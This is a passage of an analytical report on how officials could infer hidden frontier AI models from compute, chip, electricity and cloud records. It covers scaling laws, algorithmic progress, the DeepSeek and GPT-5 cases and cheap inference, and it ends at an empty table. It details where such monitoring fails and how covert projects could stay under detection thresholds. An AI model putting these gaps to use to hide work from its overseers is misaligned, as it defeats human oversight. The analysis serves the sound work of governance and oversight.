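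The amounts that officials could miss are large enough to matter. A company could complete the earlier example's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run with 100 MW of H100s. On the same assumptions, a 10 MW project would take about six months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s, and much less time with newer chips. With meters and good estimates of customer use, officials could notice that a company had given a third of its chips to undeclared work, but they could not rule out a substantial training run, much less the use of a finished model, which needs far fewer chips.

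The company's internal records would help most because officials would no longer have to subtract known uses from total compute to estimate the rest. Large clusters run scheduling software that assigns chips to jobs, and its logs can show how many chip-hours each project used. Records from the systems that run finished models can show which model handled each request. With both, officials could list the models that used the most chip time and ask about any they did not recognise. Because the company writes these records itself, officials would still need meter readings or a cloud provider's files to check that the listed jobs match the total compute used. Those sources would be better at confirming a job's size than at confirming that the company had labelled it correctly.

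### What a sudden rise in internal use would show

A change in the remainder may be easier to detect than the remainder is to measure exactly, because some errors stay the same from one quarter to the next. If a company's internal share of compute rises sharply and the company gives no reason, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how far this should change an official's mind.

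The official starts with a 10 per cent probability that the company has a model much stronger than its public ones. A company with such a model might well use it heavily, so the official puts the chance of a sharp rise at 60 per cent. Without one, the chance is 30 per cent, because new chips may have arrived early, sales may have slowed or researchers may be preparing an ordinary release. The updated probability is:

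(0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.18

Among 100 companies like this one, 10 would have the model, and 6 of those would show a rise. Of the 90 without it, 27 would also show a rise. So 6 of the 33 companies with a rise would have the model. The rise therefore increases the official's estimate of the chance that this company has the model from 10 to 18 per cent, but the innocent explanation is still far more likely.

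| What the official finds | Chance if the model exists | Chance if it does not | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp rise with no stated reason | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| The same rise, if the model needs few chips | 35% | 30% | 11% |
| A rise that the company's job records also fail to explain | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| No sharp rise | 40% | 70% | 6% |

The result depends mostly on how common innocent rises are. Job records can rule out most innocent explanations, which raises the probability from 18 to 53 per cent. An official who started with a probability of 30 per cent instead of 10 would reach 46 per cent from the unexplained rise alone. A second high quarter would add little evidence, since whatever caused the first rise has probably continued.

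When a company pays higher prices for compute, its internal use can appear to have risen even if it hasn't. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while revenue rose 47 per cent, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Dina reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. If short-term compute cost 50 per cent more and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by about 47 per cent, the same as revenue. Price alone would then explain the apparent rise in internal use. The 50 per cent is hypothetical, but an official with only the published accounts would have no better figure.

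### Covert projects in the AI 2040 scenario

Officials who cannot rule out a hidden project might still take comfort in thinking it would be too small to get far. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, makes this kind of argument for *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

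The covert project would have 0.25 per cent of the world's compute. About half of the world total goes to AI research in the scenario, so declared research would have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project. Because compute is a main driver of progress, the covert project would advance much more slowly. The scenario's world total is plausible, because AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and at its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the total would pass 200 million by the start of 2029.

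The covert project's weakness also depends on its having little access to other people's ideas. The scenario calls for progress to come mainly from more computing power rather than better methods, partly because methods can leak to covert projects. In the discussion on the AI Futures Project launch post, one critic replied that researchers might still discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware.

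The comparison is a poor fit for a company working inside its own declared data centres. Such a company does not need to divert chips or build a secret site, the steps at which a covert project is most exposed. It can also use a large part of its own compute. At the end of 2025, 30 per cent of OpenAI's compute would have been about 520,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the scenario's entire covert project. If OpenAI still had the same share of the world's compute in 2029, it would have about 17 million H100-equivalents, and 500,000 would be only 3 per cent of its compute.

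The company also would not have to wait for ideas to leak, because its hidden project could use the best methods its researchers had found. The rest of the world's total compute matters less here too, because an official looking at one company wants to know whether its hidden model is stronger than the models it has announced. In the scenario, a covert project has to compete with everyone else's combined research.

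## How well training compute predicts capability

If officials knew that a company had trained a model with exactly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total in the earlier 100 MW example, they would no longer have to count chips or guess how busy the chips had been, but they would still have to work out what the model can do.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are on average. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for this pattern, which researchers call a scaling law:

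L = e + a ÷ Nᵅ + b ÷ Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. With the constants that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data reduce it only to 1.81.

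That improvement takes about 100 times the compute, because training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could train a model with one trillion parameters on 83 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. By the 2022 constants, the two models would have almost the same loss, so officials could estimate the loss fairly well without knowing which model the company had chosen.

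But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and officials care about particular skills, such as finding flaws in software. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experimental setup. One set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one experiment but an erratic one in another that used a different model design and number of answer choices. The models in these experiments were far smaller than today's best, so the 39 per cent may not apply to the best models.

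Developers can predict capability better than outsiders because they control the data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss and the same pre-training data have the same capabilities, though those capabilities are hard to predict. An official who knows only the compute doesn't know the loss or the data.

### Models with equal compute and unequal scores

Researchers can also compare models' training compute with their test scores instead of their loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 published models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test with difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects, depended on its compute, developer and release date.

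A tenfold increase in compute raised a typical score, corrected for lucky guesses, from 50 to 69 per cent. Compute alone explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and compute, developer and date together explained 53 per cent. For 122 models from major developers, compute alone explained 45 per cent and all three together explained 64 per cent.

Much of the unexplained variation was between models from the same company. After allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. By their formula, if the less efficient model scored 50 per cent, the other would score about 78 per cent with the same compute. The efficiency gap was 186-fold on a hard mathematics test.

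Compute appeared to matter more among the very best models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to it. That result is less certain because some developers had not published the compute of their large models, so the researchers used a website's estimates. The website's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and expects that GPT-4.5 used slightly less compute. If so, the website's figure is at least eight times too high. Compute remained the main factor at the frontier when the researchers excluded all the website's estimates, but this also removed many of the models that matter most to officials.

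The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure than any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, so analysts can compare two models that have no tests in common. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between the index and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by asking people which answers they prefer.

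Ability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To measure the slope, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared the same methods and data. Ten times the compute added 0.39 points on average, with a range of 0.28 to 0.46 across the families. GPT-5 scored 0.56 points more than GPT-4.5. At the average slope, a developer that kept its methods unchanged would have needed about 28 times the compute for that improvement. That estimate ranges from 16 to more than 100 times depending on which family's slope is used, and each slope is based on only four models.

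Two models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the published index in September 2026 with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra was better at mathematics and Fable at software engineering. An official worried about hacking would need the separate scores and could not get them from total compute.

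Researchers also have less and less data for checking how well compute predicts capability. A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Analysts sometimes infer compute from test scores instead, as Epoch AI did when it used high scores to find models that might have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They cannot then use a model whose compute they inferred this way as evidence that compute predicts scores.

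Compute is a better guide to the most a developer could achieve than to the quality of a particular model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that only the top 2 per cent exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this ceiling was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics and 42 per cent on graduate-level science. On four of six tests, ceilings calculated from older models still fitted newer ones well, but the ceiling for mathematics kept rising.

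Officials could use such ceilings to judge what a training run of known size is unlikely to have achieved. But Zhang and colleagues mostly studied models that anyone can download, and they acknowledge that a new kind of method could raise the ceiling. Officials would particularly want to find a company with a secret method of that kind, but the ceiling would lead them to underestimate its model.

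### Algorithmic progress

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Researchers often describe the effect of this algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain

If efficiency triples each year, an unchanged data centre has nine times the effective compute after two years. In 90 days, the 100 MW site could then train a model that would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods. Alternatively, the company could reproduce its original model in the same time with about 9,100 H100s instead of 82,000. Those chips would need about 11 MW of IT power, which is close to the size at which sites become hard for analysts to find.

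The tripling is one of several estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by combining their ability scores with training compute and release dates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence and gives its author's best guess. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives some of the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four earlier ones.

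| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | H100s needed after two years instead of 82,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 | 13,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | 2,300 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2–50 | 820 |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | Not applicable | 23–320 |

The last column applies each central rate to the same 90-day run, and the lowest figures are not realistic plans for building a frontier model. The estimates also measure different things. Tadepalli relied mainly on the fall in compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, whereas the others concern training. MIRI measured how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. A critic on LessWrong replied that the post's result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a later model could easily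 match them with much less.

When a model is hidden, officials can use the rate of catching up to estimate how soon a small company could match last year's best model. But if they suspect that a leading company has moved far ahead, they need to know how fast its own methods are improving, and its researchers may not publish those methods.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. The 2024 study's figures imply that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

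Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer that modern language models use. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. Together they made up 88 per cent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. The main weakness is that the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

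If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small projects benefit much less from new methods than the table suggests. A company would still need large amounts of compute to take full advantage of those methods, so its chip purchases and electricity use would still help a government estimate its capability.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain comes from better training data instead. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other AI models, and they pay specialist companies to produce more. Epoch AI reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A company could improve its model this way without using more electricity, and its payments for data would not appear in chip or cloud records. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. It notes that models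 improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by effects of scale.

Some apparent savings in compute leave out what a developer used earlier. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first. An official who knew only the compute used to train the small model would badly underestimate the total needed to produce it.

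### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. An official who knew the exact totals and assumed that more compute meant a better model would probably have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

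The difference came from post-training. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found new ways to train models to reason through problems, and increasing post-training compute became at least as useful as increasing pre-training compute by the same proportion.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a developer using the old methods spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

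OpenAI might have built a better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI had too little time, because rivals were catching up, and too little compute and suitable data for the necessary experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Josh You thought using around half the company's chips for three months would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

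The company's total research compute was a better guide to its progress than the size of its final training run. Officials who tracked only the final runs would have seen a decline, although Epoch AI's spending estimates, given earlier, suggest that total compute rose. Even the company-wide figures would not have shown that a new method had made post-training so productive.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and further progress would then require larger training runs again. Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If that pattern holds, training compute predicts capability least reliably just after researchers discover a new way to use it, and more reliably as they scale the method up.

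### DeepSeek's reported training cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a compute figure, but outsiders disagreed about what it meant. The company reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules.

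In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* judges DeepSeek's models to be broadly comparable to the best American ones from mid-2024. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips.

The reported chip-hours are consistent with what DeepSeek disclosed about the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the reported time, so the training required only about 17 per cent utilisation. An official who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.4.

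DeepSeek's total stock of chips is much less certain. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The chips supposedly included at least 10,000 H100s, which Chinese companies could not legally buy. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, which the company would have had reason to conceal.

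The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's design features suit chips with slow connections, which supports DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s. CSIS notes that the company could still have had other chips too.

A company can own a large stock of chips and still do a cheap training run. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, it could have used all the reported chip-hours in less than 12 days. The $5.576 million covered only the final training of V3, not earlier experiments or staff, and was far less than the cost of buying the chips. Some commentators wrongly treated it as the price of becoming a leading AI company.

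Others made the opposite mistake of dismissing the results as Chinese propaganda, although American researchers soon reproduced some of them. CSIS argues that advanced AI still needs large numbers of chips. The savings were in line with existing trends, and developers generally use such savings to train stronger models. CSIS found it more surprising that the advance came from a Chinese company.

Records of chip ownership could have made even that less surprising. By mid-2022 High-Flyer, DeepSeek's future parent, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, so an official looking for Chinese companies with at least 10,000 A100s would have had a list of five that included High-Flyer.

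### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, not to measure how dangerous a model is. Evaluations and risk assessments would then help regulators decide what safeguards each model needs. Compute suits this initial screening because it correlates with capability, regulators can measure it early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it.

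*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each already define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls.

Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter holds despite most of the evidence against compute as a measure of capability. A first filter does not have to rank models correctly, and examining a model unnecessarily does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. But regulators have to set the threshold low enough to catch dangerous models. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. A filter at that level might have missed GPT-5 while selecting weaker models. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below even the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

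The right threshold also depends on which models officials want to find. If they want to find every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. With efficiency tripling each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to catch models of the same capability. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments would need to monitor a growing amount of compute for this reason. If officials want to find only models stronger than any public one, the threshold can rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

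When a company does not report its training runs, officials can apply a threshold to its chip count instead. The threshold is most useful for ruling out small companies. A company with a hundredth of the leaders' training compute would need methods 100 times as efficient to match them. Mertens and colleagues estimated that major developers' largest advantages over small ones were about 60-fold, for Nvidia and Microsoft, and advantages of that size appeared among smaller models rather than at the frontier. A small company could still surprise officials with a new method or by training on a larger model's outputs, but it is less likely to have the world's strongest model.

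The largest companies have enough chips to pass any such filter, whether or not they have a hidden model. That is a good reason to examine their unreleased models, but officials can't use the filter to determine which company has a hidden model or when that model finished training. The defence also depends on regulators being able to examine a company more closely once it passes the filter. If the company has not reported a model and officials have no power to demand access, they can learn from the filter only that the company had enough compute to train one.

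## The objection that a trained model is cheap to run

Once a company has trained a model, it can run it on a tiny fraction of the chips that produced it. This fact leads to the most serious objection to judging AI capability from electricity, chip and cloud records:

1. Training a powerful model takes so much compute that it leaves visible records.
2. Running the finished model takes far less.
3. A company's ordinary computing hides use on that smaller scale.
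4. So the records cannot show what the model can do.

The three premises are largely true of the biggest AI companies. The conclusion is right about a company that uses a few copies of a hidden model for expert work, but weaker for one that uses the model on a large scale.

### How visible training is

Few companies publish enough detail to compare the resources needed to train a model with those needed to run it. Reflection did so for Beam, a model that anyone can download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pre-trained it on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days and then used about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew about 2.1 kW, as in the similar servers described below, pre-training needed roughly 13 MW and reinforcement learning roughly 22 MW. A utility would notice a customer of that size,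 but these loads are not far above the 10 MW or so below which sites become hard to find from outside.

Leading models take much more compute to train than Beam did. By the 6 × N × D formula, Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/150 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Beam is also weaker than the best downloadable models. It solved 43 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 74 per cent. Electricity and chip-purchase records should therefore show the training of a leading model, but may not reveal the training of a good model that falls short of the best.

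Officials may also fail to recognise that those records come from training. During Beam's reinforcement learning, about 80 to 84 per cent of the chips ran the model to produce attempts at problems, and the rest updated it. That stage used about twice as many chip-hours as pre-training, so more than half the chip time of the two stages together went on inference, which may look much like serving customers from outside.

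Even so, a company has to train a model before it can use it, so officials who become suspicious can search old meter readings and invoices for a period when the training could have happened. They can then estimate an upper limit on the size of the training run.

### The hardware a finished model needs

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a cybersecurity director who said that a model near the frontier needs at least 8 to 16 chips in a standard set-up, and 72 or more if it is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. This is one person's estimate, but the higher number matches what manufacturers now sell. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes racks of 72 or more closely linked chips as the emerging unit for deploying large models. Such a rack would draw about 150 kW.

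Published measurements show that a large model can run on much less hardware. Reflection ran Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, on four Nvidia B300 chips. To make it fit, the company stored most of the parameters in four bits each, and the model kept about 99 per cent of its median test score. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports running Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, on eight workstation cards, and another large model on four.

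An operator who accepts slow answers can go lower still. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) cites a system that runs DeepSeek-V3 at about 16 tokens a second by splitting the work between graphics chips and ordinary processors. Running nonstop, it would write about 1.4 million tokens a day.

A hidden frontier model could be several times larger than Beam. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A single server with eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA, so the model would fit. Companies have good reasons to use bigger systems, such as serving many people quickly, but a company with only a few internal users could do without them. Even a 72-chip rack has less than 1 per cent as many chips as Reflection used to train Beam.

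The price of a given level of capability is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a widely used set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a weighted average that left out one distorted group of results. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had a median of 50-fold a year and a range of 9- to 900-fold. At 27- to 73-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $14 to $37 in a year.

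The number of chips needed falls more slowly than prices do, because prices also reflect faster chips and competition between companies. The trend describes capabilities that some model already has, so a new model that is more capable than any public one may still be expensive to run.

### One megawatt of Beam

A small hypothetical site with 1 MW of IT power illustrates how much work a finished model can do. NVIDIA lists a server with eight B300s at 14.5 kW. As in the earlier 100 MW example, the calculation adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment. The speed, 457 tokens a second per chip, comes from Reflection's replay of recorded coding sessions, in which four chips served 64 sessions at once.

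| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,000 kW ÷ (14.5 kW × 1.14) | about 60 |
| Chips | 60 × 8 | 480 |
| Copies of Beam | 480 ÷ 4 | 120 |
| Sessions at the same time | 120 × 64 | 7,680 |
| Output per second | 480 × 457 tokens | about 219,000 tokens |
| Output per day | 219,000 × 86,400 seconds | about 19 billion tokens |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives two ways to compare the site's output with a person's. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the site would match the output of 79,000 people.

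The other comparison is more useful because it measures finished work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. If Beam used tokens at the same rate, the site could do the daily work of about 2,400 to 24,000 people. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post, suggests watching whether future systems can stay within the low tens of millions of tokens per workday. At 30 million, the site would do the work of about 630 people.

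These figures cover only tasks that the model can complete, and Beam fails more than half of the DeepSWE tasks. A stronger model would probably generate text more slowly. Kimi K3 uses 4.4 times as many parameters per token as Beam, so if speed fell in proportion, 1 MW would do the daily work of about 530 to 5,300 people. Even at the low estimates, a site that looks like an ordinary commercial building from outside could do the work of a large team of engineers.

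### How ordinary use hides a model

With B300s, 1 MW of IT power supports roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million in December 2025, so the site in the example would account for 0.07 per cent of its compute. In the earlier compute-accounting example, officials with meters at every site could still miss about 100 MW. A smaller company would find the same use harder to hide, since 1,200 H100-equivalents would be almost a quarter of the total for a company with 5,000 H100s.

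Heavy internal use is also normal at a leading AI company, so inspectors who found hundreds of agents running all night would be seeing ordinary research activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that two months earlier the heaviest 1 per cent of the company's users were already running over 60 hours of agent work a day.

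A company's total chip use can hide large changes in the use of one model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. By these percentages, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in reinforcement learning, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Even a perfect record of that total would not have shown an official that use of the company's most worrying model had more than halved.

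### Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's mathematics model

Two cases from 2026 show what officials could have learned from compute records about models whose strength outsiders did not yet know.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

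Before the announcement, an official with good compute records would have known that Anthropic could train a leading model. But by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had more compute, so an official who ranked companies by capacity would have looked at them first. Anthropic's chip purchases and electricity use would not have shown that its model would be skilled at hacking rather than, say, medicine. An official who relied on the trend in public models would have expected this level of hacking skill about seven months later.

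In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026). Most results took, on average, as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal).

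OpenAI did not say how many chips that involves. Suppose each hour of thinking occupied a whole eight-chip server and every problem took three hours, including the ones the model failed to solve:

4,000 problems × 3 hours × 8 chips = 96,000 chip-hours

The 1 MW site could do this in just over eight days. All the chips that OpenAI was using in December 2025 could do it in about eight minutes. If the true requirement were ten times larger, the 1 MW site would still finish within three months.

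OpenAI could produce hundreds of mathematical results with too little compute to notice in its electricity use. Officials could have learned from the records that the company had more compute than any other developer, but not whether it planned to use that compute for chatbots or mathematics. Mathematicians could judge the model's ability only after reading its proofs.

Outsiders know about both models because their makers chose to announce them, so these cases don't indicate how many strong models companies have kept secret, or for how long.

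### When strong performance needs heavy inference

A model often does better when it computes for longer on each task, which is known as inference scaling. The examples so far don't account for this. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that using more inference per task reduces the number of tasks a company can do at once. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many.

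If the same work needed 100 times as much compute, the 1 MW site would do the work of 24 to 240 people instead of 2,400 to 24,000. To restore the original output, the company would need 100 MW, which is much harder to overlook. The increase can be even larger. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. If Beam needed that much more, the 1 MW site would do the work of at most two or three people.

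This is the best reply to the claim that a hidden model is cheap to run, since the most impressive results may be the most expensive ones. But inference scaling also helps the other side of the argument, because a company can use it to make up for a smaller training run. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

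Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 10,000 times the usual inference adds the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the earlier assumptions, 146 H100s could complete the 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 100 days, which would leave almost no trace in electricity or chip records. *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, raises the same concern about regulations that depend on training compute.

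Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea against published models' scores and found a similar trade-off. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten required about 25 times as much inference. One example suggests a smaller increase. To reach 70 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, a 14-fold difference. Models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the difference in compute was probably less than 14-fold.

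The disagreement is over how far a company can take this exchange. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores rose more and more slowly as models used more tokens, then levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. Ord acknowledges that many methods reach such a plateau, but expected developers to keep moving it to higher token counts. The data partly support this, since newer models could generally make good use of more tokens than older ones.

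Larger training runs seem to be an advantage on difficult work. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model improved about five times as much with each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one improved more on a test of customer-service tasks.

The evidence suggests that a thousandfold reduction in training compute is unlikely but a tenfold reduction is realistic. Even a tenfold reduction is a problem for officials, because a company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is at the edge of the European threshold and well below the American ones. But this evidence comes from public models on public tests, and a company with a better method for using inference might keep it secret.

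Heavy inference is also easier than training to divide among buildings, as Ord notes, because copies of a model working on separate tasks need to exchange little data. Officials looking for heavy inference should therefore add up a company's compute across all its sites, including rented ones, rather than concentrate on the largest data centre.

### Three uses of a hidden model

How much officials can learn from the records depends on what the company does with its model. The estimates below are based on Beam, and a stronger model could need several times as much power.

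| Use | Compute needed | Trace in outside records |
|---|---|---|
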